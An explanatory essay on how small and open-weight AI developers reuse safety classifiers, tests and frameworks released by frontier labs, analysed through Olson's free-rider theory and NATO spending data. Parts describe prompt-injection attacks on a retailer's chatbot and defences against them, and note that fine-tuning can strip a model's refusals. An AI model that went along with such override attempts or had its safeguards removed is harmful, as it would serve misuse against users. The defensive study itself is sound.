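# How smaller and open-weight AI developers use safety tools released by frontier labs

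## The tools, the developers and the dispute

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish some of the tools they use to make those models safer. Smaller developers build on these tools, often without publishing comparable work of their own. For example, a firm of ten people that wants a chatbot for its customers might download a free chat model and a second free model, made by a large AI company, that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The firm uses the second model to check messages before they reach the first, and publishes nothing about safety itself.

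Real companies come close to this. OctoAI (2024), which ran models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral on its servers for other businesses, described using Llama Guard, a free labelling model from Meta, to search samples of its traffic for unsafe requests that other filters had missed. But OctoAI also employed a head of trust and safety, who was building the sampling system around Meta's model. Observers disagree about whether companies like these are taking unfair advantage of the labs' spending or doing what the labs hoped they would.

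### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a download can give someone a very expensive model for free.

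Most developers who release model weights withhold the training data and training code, so Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source" and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers do this to adapt a model to uses such as legal drafting or a minority language. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small changes that looked harmless.

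Companies that download a model's weights do not automatically get the filters and fixes that come with paid online access to a closed model. The developer who released the weights can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Much of the demand for other developers' safety tools presumably comes from companies that have to add these protections themselves.

### Four kinds of tool

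The tools fall into four kinds, and they save a borrower quite different things.

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A developer can pass every message through Llama Guard, for example, and block whatever it labels unsafe. Using a released classifier mostly saves the developer human labour. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's in-house red team (specialists in provoking bad behaviour from models) labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, with four labels for each pair, or nearly 56,000 judgements. Training then took only 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. Many small firms could rent such a machine, but far fewer could find a comparable red team.

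Attack methods and ready-made tests are another kind of tool. They come from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Meta's CyberSec Eval is a set of tests that measures how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Meta's security specialists helped write it, drawing on industry standards, so a developer that borrows it does not need its own specialists to write the questions, though it still has to run the tests and act on the results.

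Training recipes are methods for making the model itself behave better. In constitution-style training, which Anthropic described in 2022, a developer has a model judge and revise answers against written principles, then trains on the results. Another recipe removes harmful material from the data before training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. A developer that borrows a published recipe avoids failed experiments but still has to do the training run, so recipes are of little use to a company that does no training.

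A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. For example, it might require extra safeguards before release once testing can no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A developer that adapts an existing framework saves the work of deciding which dangers to look for and what thresholds to set, but the framework does not come with evaluators or test results.

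### December 2023

The release of Llama Guard is a convenient starting date for the practice. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama*, published on 7 December 2023, introduced Llama Guard and CyberSec Eval as the first parts of a project of open safety tools licensed for commercial use.

Before Llama Guard, Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure equivalent already labelled text for outside developers for free or at low cost. Inan and colleagues objected that each enforced a fixed policy, ran only on its owner's servers and could not distinguish the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what a model answers. Developers could download the Llama Guard classifier, rewrite its list of harm categories and fine-tune it.

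Developers rewrote the list. The lesson *moderation & safety*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose players choose between safe, moderate and mature settings, each with its own custom Llama Guard policy. By the end of February 2024, less than three months after the release, OctoAI's customers were using the classifier in live products.

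The date has limited importance because labs were already sharing more loosely. The prompts Meta's red team worked with came from a dataset that Anthropic had published in 2022.

### Who borrows

Three groups of developers tend to run together in this dispute, and the argument looks different for each of them.

Small companies that deploy models but don't train any are probably the largest group. For *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with one such company, an Australian online retailer called All Table Sports. They write that these businesses generally have no dedicated AI or security engineers and often know little about the risks. The researchers gave the retailer's chatbot two defences against messages that try to override its instructions. One was a set of written rules in the chatbot's prompt, and the other was a ready-made detector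 called GenTel-Shield, which they used without further training. They tested three models with 250 ordinary customer questions and 250 attacks. With no defences, the models caught about 1 percent of the attacks or fewer. The written rules alone caught at least 99.6 percent. GenTel-Shield alone scored around 89 to 90 percent on F1, a measure that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how rarely it raises a false alarm.

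Somewhat surprisingly, the rules did better than the borrowed detector, but the figure may overstate their performance because the researchers had refined them by repeated testing against known attack patterns. The retailer, which sells table-tennis tables, did none of this work itself, and it is unclear what safety research such a company should have published.

Small labs and groups that do train models can use recipes and frameworks as well as classifiers, and can share their own findings. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The French company Mistral is near the top of this group. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating inputs, while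 its peers had extensive safety frameworks.

Some open-weight developers are large companies. Alibaba, which releases the Qwen models, is one of China's largest technology companies. NVIDIA sells most of the chips that AI runs on. Meta has released its Llama models with open weights for years, and OpenAI, a frontier lab, released two open-weight models in August 2025. In December 2026 the most capable American open-weight model came from Amazon. The term "open-weight" describes how a company releases a model, not the company's budget, so a missing safety report from Alibaba means something different from one from a ten-person firm.

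A developer's size also does not determine whether it releases or borrows safety tools. Meta built Llama Guard on Anthropic's data and then gave it away. The comparison of guard models in *BELLS-O* (2026) includes NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard, whose name indicates that NVIDIA started from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, presents a filtering feature that runs on Llama Guard, so Cloudflare passes a borrowed classifier on to its customers. Mistral, another borrower, has since released its own safety classifier, Shieldstral, which anyone can download.

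### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier, so borrowed safety tools are guarding systems that could do more damage than if they were years behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures grow daily until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's lag, for example, was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The figures also exclude unreleased closed models, so the gap to the labs' best private models may be larger.

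Other measurements are similar. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months in *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider for hacking skills, which matter more for safety than most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and placed it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its previous internal evaluations of open-weight models. The American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". These findings are compatible because closed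 models made some very large jumps in hacking ability in the spring of 2026, and when progress is that fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

Safeguards have not kept up in the same way. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A free classifier would help a company that runs GLM-5.2 and worries about customers misusing it, but it would not stop someone who downloads the model to attack a hospital, because that person would not install the classifier.

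### Free riding, or the plan working

Most of what the labs publish is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Ten thousand people can download the weights of a Meta classifier without affecting Meta's own copy. *Position* (2025), which argues that governments should require frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, makes the optimistic case for sharing such goods. It argues that shared models, methods and datasets make safety research easier to enter, bring more people into it, and benefit the labs as well.

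Free riding means benefiting from a shared good without paying a share of its cost. The standard example is a ship that steers by a lighthouse whose upkeep other ships pay for. The free rider does not dim the light, so any damage comes later, when too few people are willing to pay for the next lighthouse. Bengio and colleagues describe this mechanism for society's general resilience to AI harms, where the benefits are spread so widely that each party has reason to invest too little. They do not apply it to safety classifiers, but the argument extends to them easily.

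On one reading of the evidence, frontier labs pay for red teams and failed experiments, while smaller developers use the results and contribute little in return. The economist Mancur Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning that a large member of a group bears a greater share of a common cost than it receives of the benefit. He used "exploitation" as a technical term that doesn't imply bad intentions.

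On the other reading, there is no cause for complaint because the borrowers are doing what the publishers asked. Meta wrote in its 2023 announcement that it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers and hoped they would customise Llama Guard for their own uses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, also argues that open tools let developers control their own safety measures without depending on a supplier that may change a model while they are using it. If the aim was widespread use, a small firm that installs the classifier without writing about it counts as a success.

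*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that tests, datasets and fine-tuning techniques from volunteers and open projects often end up enriching the large closed labs. It calls those labs' commitment to openness "tenuous at best".

The publishers' motives are mixed, as the dispute over open-weight models showed in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported the two labs' shared position on 22 July. It also reported the charge from critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, that closer scrutiny of open models would entrench the biggest companies. Within a week OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google in signing a letter supporting open-weight AI, but Anthropic had not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps to predict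 its position, since a chip maker gains from every additional model, while a lab that sells access to a closed one may not. A company can give away safety tools out of concern for safety and also expect to profit when more people run its models or buy its chips.

Both readings fit the ten-person firm with its borrowed classifier, and choosing between them requires facts that the scene leaves out. If the firm would otherwise have run its chatbot with no filter, the free tool made somebody safer without replacing any other safety work. The exploitation reading is more plausible when a well-funded open-weight developer drops plans for its own red team because Llama Guard exists. The choice also depends largely on whether borrowers send back corrections and test results, and on who pays to keep the tools up to date as models change.

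## How the exploitation argument works

The exploitation reading is based on an argument that Mancur Olson published in 1965. Suppose several parties want the same shared good, and one of them values it far more than the rest. That party provides as much as it wants for itself. The others then already have more than they would have provided for themselves, so they provide none.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, developed the argument for military alliances and tested it on NATO. They counted something as a collective good if it is non-rival or if excluding nonpayers is not feasible. A safety tool on a public download page meets both conditions. Before publication it is only non-rival, because the lab can still keep it private. NATO had less choice about whom to protect, because an alliance that defends France and Germany against an attack from the east also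 protects Belgium, whether or not Belgium pays.

They explained the mechanism with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it would buy more on its own. If the two form an alliance and each keeps buying what it bought alone, both enjoy the combined total. Neither thinks the last unit of that total is worth its price, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total has fallen to the amount it wanted alone, but Little Atlantis still has more than it wanted, so it keeps cutting until it pays nothing.

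### A worked example with two labs

The same thing happens with a large and a small AI lab that use one pool of safety tools. Write G for total spending on the pool and g for a lab's own part of it. Each lab's payoff is

v·ln(G) − g

where v measures how much the lab values the tools and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so the tenth unit of spending helps less than the second. Let v be 10 for the large lab and 2 for the small one.

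An extra unit of spending is worth v/G to a lab and costs it 1, so the lab gains by spending more only while G is below its v. The large lab wants G to be 10 and the small lab wants it to be 2. Once the large lab has paid 10, another unit is worth only 0.2 to the small lab, so the small lab pays nothing. This is exploitation in Olson's sense, because the small lab gets 2/12 of the benefit, or 17 percent, and bears none of the cost.

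However, the large lab would spend 10 and get the same payoff even if the small lab did not exist. The arrangement is lopsided, but the reuse does not leave the large lab worse off.

The two labs together spend too little, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. Their joint gain from an extra unit is 12/G, so the efficient total is 12, but they stop at 10. The loss is very small, since going from 10 to 12 would cost 2 and bring benefits of about 2.19, a net gain of about 0.19. The loss grows with more borrowers. With a hundred small labs, each with a v of 2, the efficient total is 210, but the large lab still spends 10 and the others spend nothing. Another unit of spending would then be worth 21 to the whole group, but no small lab would get more than 0.2 of that. Any harm from borrowing is therefore more likely to come from tools that nobody builds than from anything the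 borrowers take from the large lab.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the general version of this result, for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The "large" party in this argument is therefore the one with the highest ratio, which isn't necessarily the richest. A small specialist company that could build classifiers at a twentieth of the large lab's cost would want G to be 40, and it would end up paying for the pool. The work can also fall to the party with higher costs. If the small lab could build tools at half the large lab's cost, it would want G to be 4, which is still below 10, so the large lab would still build everything, at twice the necessary cost.

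Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large member could rarely make a credible threat to stop paying unless a small one contributed, because the large member would lose most by carrying it out. In the example, if the large lab stopped spending altogether, the small lab would pay 2 and both would have tools worth 2. The large lab would be about 6.1 units worse off and the small lab about 5.2. This result depends on how much more the large lab values the tools. Varian shows that when two parties value the good about equally, whichever can commit first may leave the other to pay. With these numbers, the large lab would gain from walking away first if the other lab's v were above about 3.7. That might be true of a company like Alibaba, but hardly of a firm of ten people.

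In the formula, the small lab pays exactly zero partly because money has the same value to a lab however much it has already spent. In practice, a lab that has spent heavily will be more reluctant to spend again, and a lab that gets free tools has money left over, some of which it may put into more tools. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his theory, Olson (2008) says that such effects make the result less extreme but tend not to remove it. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception, all-out war, in which a country might not reduce its own effort at all when an ally helps. They noted that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces mobilised. A developer that added a borrowed classifier without cutting any of its existing safety work would be responding in the same way.

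### When the borrower is a competitor

In the example, the small lab benefits and the large lab loses nothing. That may not hold if the small lab sells a rival chatbot, since better filters could help it win the large lab's customers.

Suppose the large lab loses half of whatever the small lab gains from the tools. The large lab's gain from the pool then falls from 10·ln(G) to 9·ln(G), so it spends 9 instead of 10, and reuse leaves it about 2.3 units worse off than if the small lab did not exist. This gives the large lab a reason to keep its tools private. If it did, it would spend 10 on its own tools, the small lab would spend 2 on separate ones, and the large lab would be about 1.6 units better off than if it published. Total spending would be 12, which was the efficient total when the labs shared tools, but the small lab would have only the 2 units' worth of tools it paid for itself.

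So a lab that publishes its tools in spite of close competitors presumably expects to lose little by it, or to gain something else.

### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

The example also assumes that contributions add up. Varian takes two alternatives from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who compared them in 1983. Only the largest contribution counts towards a best-shot good, while only the smallest counts towards a weakest-link good. Varian illustrates both with a city's defences. The defences are a best-shot good if there are several walls and only the highest matters, and a weakest-link good if there is one wall that an enemy can cross at its lowest point.

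A general-purpose safety classifier is close to a best-shot good, because a developer that can download the best one has little use for the second best. The large lab still pays 10 and the small lab nothing. But if the small lab spends 2 on its own classifier, both labs will keep using the better one and the 2 is wasted. It makes little sense to criticise a small developer for not building a worse version of Llama Guard. Contributing money or corrections to the existing tool would be more useful.

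The exploitation argument does not hold for weakest-link goods, whose level is set by the smallest contribution. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will give it, so the risk to everyone depends heavily on the least careful deployer. Let each lab's spending now be the effort it puts into protecting its own systems, and let G be the smaller of the two efforts. The small lab will spend no more than 2. The large lab would like 10, but spending more than 2 would not raise G, so both spend 2, although the efficient level is 6 each.

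In this case, the large lab wants the small lab to borrow its safety tools. If it publishes a tool that halves the small lab's cost of protection, the small lab will find it worthwhile to raise its effort to 4, which costs it the same 2 units as before. The large lab then spends 2 more units to match that effort and gains about 6.9, for a net gain of about 4.9. It would therefore profit from giving the tool away if building and publishing it cost less than that, even if the small lab gave nothing back. The large lab would also be willing to pay the small lab to raise its effort further.

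Varian finds that when parties' costs of taking care differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a higher cost. He proposes a legal standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it and causes a failure. A free safety tool lowers the cost of meeting such a standard but gives developers no new reason to meet it.

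The experimental evidence fits the distinction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in turn under each kind of rule. As they expected, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. They also note that people generally free ride far less than the traditional theory implies.

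Most real cases are mixtures. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, counts most but the others still count. AI safety tools are probably goods of this kind. A second classifier helps if it catches what the first one misses, and a careful deployer protects its own customers even if another deployer is careless.

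### When the provider also gains privately

Olson and Zeckhauser knew that military spending often serves a country's own purposes. When Portugal raised troops to fight the independence movement in Angola, it may also have strengthened NATO. Such private benefits give small members a reason to contribute. They drew the odd conclusion that distrust among allies need not weaken an alliance, because allies who distrust one another may keep larger forces.

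Todd Sandler and his co-authors made the distinction between shared and private benefits central to the theory. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) summarises their joint-product model, in which the same military spending produces some benefits for all allies and others for the spender alone. Weapons that deter an enemy protect every ally, while weapons that limit damage at home mostly protect their owner. The larger the private part, the less a small ally can rely on a big one's spending, and the less exploitation there should be.

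Suppose the large lab gets back 0.2 in sales or reputation for every unit it spends on tools. Each unit then has a net cost of 0.8, so the lab spends 12.5. The efficient total also rises, to 15, so there is still a shortfall. The lab gets back 2.5 of what it spends, which leaves a net burden of 10. Treating its published spending of 12.5 as the burden would therefore overstate it by a quarter.

Small labs can also benefit from their own safety work. A group that adapts a classifier to a language its users speak does so mainly for those users, but if it publishes the result, other developers benefit too. Small developers are probably most likely to contribute in this way, and a count of the general-purpose classifiers they have released would not include these adaptations.

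### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger allies would spend a larger share of their national income on defence. They checked this against 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 percent. They ranked the countries by size of economy and by defence share, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, 7.7 percent. Without Portugal, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.73.

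Their best evidence concerns pipelines and supply depots. NATO members split the cost of these by negotiated percentages, so each country paid only part of the cost of any addition. Here the pattern reversed, and larger countries spent a smaller share of their income than smaller ones did (the correlation between size and share was −0.54). The difference suggests that the rule for splitting costs matters more than the character of the countries. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

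The same kind of rule would solve the two-lab example. If the large lab paid ten twelfths of every unit and the small lab two twelfths, both would want G to be exactly 12. The small lab would still prefer the old arrangement, because it would pay 2 for an improvement worth less than 0.4 to it. A rule that split only the cost of going from 10 to 12 would leave both labs slightly better off.

Later researchers have criticized the original test. Plümper and Neumayer object that large countries have military interests unrelated to their allies. The United States had troops in 150 countries and about 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers, and even without an alliance it would have spent a larger share of its income on its military than Denmark. They also report that Sandler and Forbes found a correlation of only 0.319 for 1960, falling to 0.099 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.635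 for 1960 with different data, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the data used.

To get around the problem, Plümper and Neumayer measured how each ally's spending grew between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American and Soviet spending. They counted an ally as a free rider if its combined response was less than proportional. All but one of the smaller allies were free riders by this definition, but the smallest were no worse than the middle-sized ones. With Portugal left out, location predicted free riding better than size did, and allies farther from Moscow free rode more. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method would wrongly count a country as a full contributor if it began with very low spending and then kept pace.

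NATO may not be typical either. *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarizes a study by the political scientist Josh Alley of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. It reports little evidence that economically small members free ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group where Alley worked, suggests that security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that allies bargain over who pays.

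Recent spending looks even less like the 1964 figures. According to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), NATO expects Lithuania to spend 5.33 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, Estonia 5.11 percent and Latvia 4.92 percent, while the United States spends a little over 3 percent. Euronews (2026) noted that countries close to Russia dominate the rankings. The United States still pays most of the cost in absolute terms. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* puts its share of the alliance's spending that year at 60 percent and its share of the alliance's GDP at 52 percent.

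Olson and Zeckhauser could reply that their theory was always about how much a country values defence, and that they had said a country on the enemy's border might value it more. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can observe these valuations directly. The weaker claim still stands that many members of a group contribute less than they would if they took everyone's benefit into account. The claim that the smallest members fall furthest short has not held up well.

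A frontier lab's safety budget mostly protects its own products, much as the American defence budget serves American interests around the world. Comparing the lab's budget with a small developer's therefore does little to show whether the small developer is exploiting anyone.

### Five tests of exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates the economist's question of how to supply public goods efficiently when people are tempted not to contribute from the moral philosopher's question of when and why free riding is wrong. Olson and Zeckhauser addressed only the economic question. They insisted that no moral conclusions follow from their model, and thought it would be useless for the United States to lecture its allies about fair shares. In Olson's technical sense, a lopsided split of costs is enough for exploitation. Accusing a developer of exploitation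 in the ordinary sense requires more, and five tests seem to cover most of what is required.

The test for **disproportion** is whether the borrower's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit. The small lab in the example meets this test because it gets 17 percent of the benefit and bears none of the cost. In practice, the benefit is very hard to measure, and a developer's size or revenue is a poor substitute for it. The cost calculation should count corrections and test results that a borrower sends back toward the borrower's share, and should exclude whatever the provider recovers through sales or reputation.

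In the basic example, the provider is no worse off than if the borrower did not exist. It is worse off when the borrower takes its customers, and could also be worse off if borrowers needed a lot of help with the tool. For a weakest-link good, the provider may be better off when others borrow.

**Underprovision.** Is there less of the tool than everyone together would be willing to pay for, and would a contribution from the borrower help? The shortfall was trivial with one small lab and enormous with a hundred. Signs of underprovision would include classifiers that nobody updates, or languages that many developers need but no tool covers well. Whether a contribution would help also depends on what it is, since one more mediocre classifier would do little about either problem.

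How much a borrower can be expected to contribute depends on its abilities, and Alibaba could do far more than a retailer with no AI engineers. Such a retailer can't be expected to run a red team, but it might be able to report that a filter keeps blocking innocent questions about table-tennis bats.

**Lack of consent.** The charge of exploitation is weaker if the provider agreed to the reuse. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if European allies appear to be free riding, it is because of a Cold War bargain with the United States under which they would not acquire nuclear weapons. If so, the United States got something it wanted in exchange for carrying more of the cost. Meta's 2023 announcement makes its consent even clearer. But consent to use a tool doesn't cover everything a borrower might do with it. A company that installs an old version of Meta's free classifier,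 never tests it and then advertises its chatbot as safe has stayed within the licence, but it is taking advantage of Meta's work in a way Meta may not have had in mind.

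## Safety classifiers: how they work and how they are reused

Llama Guard is a single-purpose language model. It takes in a conversation and a list of forbidden content, and outputs a verdict of one or two lines. The company that installs it has to decide how to respond to that verdict.

### One message through Llama Guard

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." Before Llama Guard can classify this exchange, the company's software inserts it into a prompt with four parts. The first part states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is the hazard taxonomy, a numbered list of harm categories describing what each one forbids. The third is the conversation. The fourth is an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the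 answer is "unsafe", to list the codes of the violated categories on the second.

The software fills in the form twice, changing only the wording, so that the same model can check both the user and the chatbot. When checking the user, Llama Guard outputs "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks no rule on the list. When checking the chatbot, it outputs "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning.

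The company can also get a score between 0 and 1. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token. The company then picks a threshold and blocks messages that score above it. If a message scores 0.3, a homework app for children with a threshold of 0.2 would block it, while a tool for crime novelists with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones.

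Above the threshold, the software might refuse to continue, show a warning, alert a human moderator or keep a record. The company also chooses where to put the filter. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which carries Meta's description of the fourth version, compares the options. An input filter stops a harmful request before the chatbot starts to answer. An output filter lets the chatbot try to handle a bad request well, and intervenes only if the answer is harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more. A company can use both if it is willing to pay for two extra checks per exchange.

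### How Meta trained it

Meta's researchers started with the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, partly to keep running costs down for users. They had an internal Llama model write new replies to the prompts from Anthropic's dataset, some of which complied with harmful requests and some of which refused. In the dataset that the red team labelled, just over half of the user messages were safe and 3,915 involved criminal planning, but only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm.

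A model trained on this data could memorise which subjects count as unsafe and ignore the list in the form. To discourage this, the researchers altered some of the examples. In some, they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate, and in others they deleted the categories it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. Memorising that theft is unsafe would produce wrong answers on many of these examples, so the model had to learn to use the list. This training lets developers who reuse the model edit the list and expect the verdicts to change.

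Inan and colleagues then tested Llama Guard on a public dataset that OpenAI had labelled according to its own policy. They scored how well it caught harmful messages without false alarms across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's list of categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples of each OpenAI category raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. A developer could therefore apply Llama Guard to another company's policy fairly well without further training, though most of that performance came without changing the list.

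### The MLCommons taxonomy and later versions

The six categories in the first Llama Guard were Meta's own sample list. Later versions use a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It has 13 hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas or anthrax
- hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content
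- defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections
- specialized advice, meaning financial, medical or legal advice, or claims that something dangerous is safe

Meta added a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, for chatbots that can run programs. The advice to steal a tiger would probably fall under Meta's category for non-violent crimes, which includes theft.

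Two lists can use the same category name for different rules. In Meta's first list, a reply to a user who expressed an intent to self-harm was a violation if it didn't include links to health resources, even if it was supportive. The newer definition covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A company that upgraded without reading the definitions could unknowingly change its policy on suicide.

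A classifier may also lack the current facts it needs for some categories, for example to recognise defamation or a false polling date. Meta recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter a lot. The MLCommons list does not cover attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, for which Meta offers a separate detector called Prompt Guard.

Llama Guard has grown since 2023, although the third version also came in a small size. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the main model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists 14 categories and eight languages, while its entry for the small one, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, lists 13 categories.

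| Version | Base model | Parameters | Categories | Languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6 | English | No |
| 2 (2024) | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11 | English | No |
| 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 or 3.2 | 1, 8 or 11 billion | 13 or 14 | 8 in the main model | One at a time, in the 11-billion model |
| 4 (2025) | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | 14 | English and at least 7 others | Several at once |

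Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. Each Scout layer that Meta cut down had one shared block, which handled every token, and sixteen specialised blocks, which handled only the tokens that a router sent them. Meta kept only the shared block, then trained the smaller model on data from Llama Guard 3 and on new examples in more languages and with several images. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless ones.

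### Classifiers that read a written policy

Older classifiers are tied more closely to a fixed taxonomy than Llama Guard is. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy it enforces. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier and may need new labels.

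On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that work differently. They read the deployer's own written policy with each message they check, then write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, for example, and a review site could write one on fake reviews. If the model keeps flagging the wrong posts, the deployer can read its reasoning, rewrite a sentence of the policy and try again without retraining the model. Llama Guard is somewhere in between. It also reads its categories from the form, but it gives its verdict without reasoning, and its training tied it closely to Meta's list.

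OpenAI made the two models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, by further training its open-weight gpt-oss chat models. The resulting models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3 percent and the smaller one 43.6 percent on an internal test. These figures understate how accurately the models apply a single policy, because OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about every one. With five policies, for instance, a model that had an independent 86 percent chance of being right on each would score only about 47 percent. Both released models did better than the original gpt-oss models, which scored about 32 percent, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 Thinking,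 which scored 43.2 percent. The highest score, 52.2 percent, came from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI did not release.

The two model sizes did about equally well on public tests. Both had an F1 score of 82.9 percent on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the smaller model scored 79.9 percent and the larger one 79.3. A developer with limited hardware therefore seems to lose little by choosing the smaller model.

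OpenAI states two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it, especially on complex risks. OpenAI continues to make specialised classifiers itself, and in November 2026 it published a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). Second, writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. To reduce this internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

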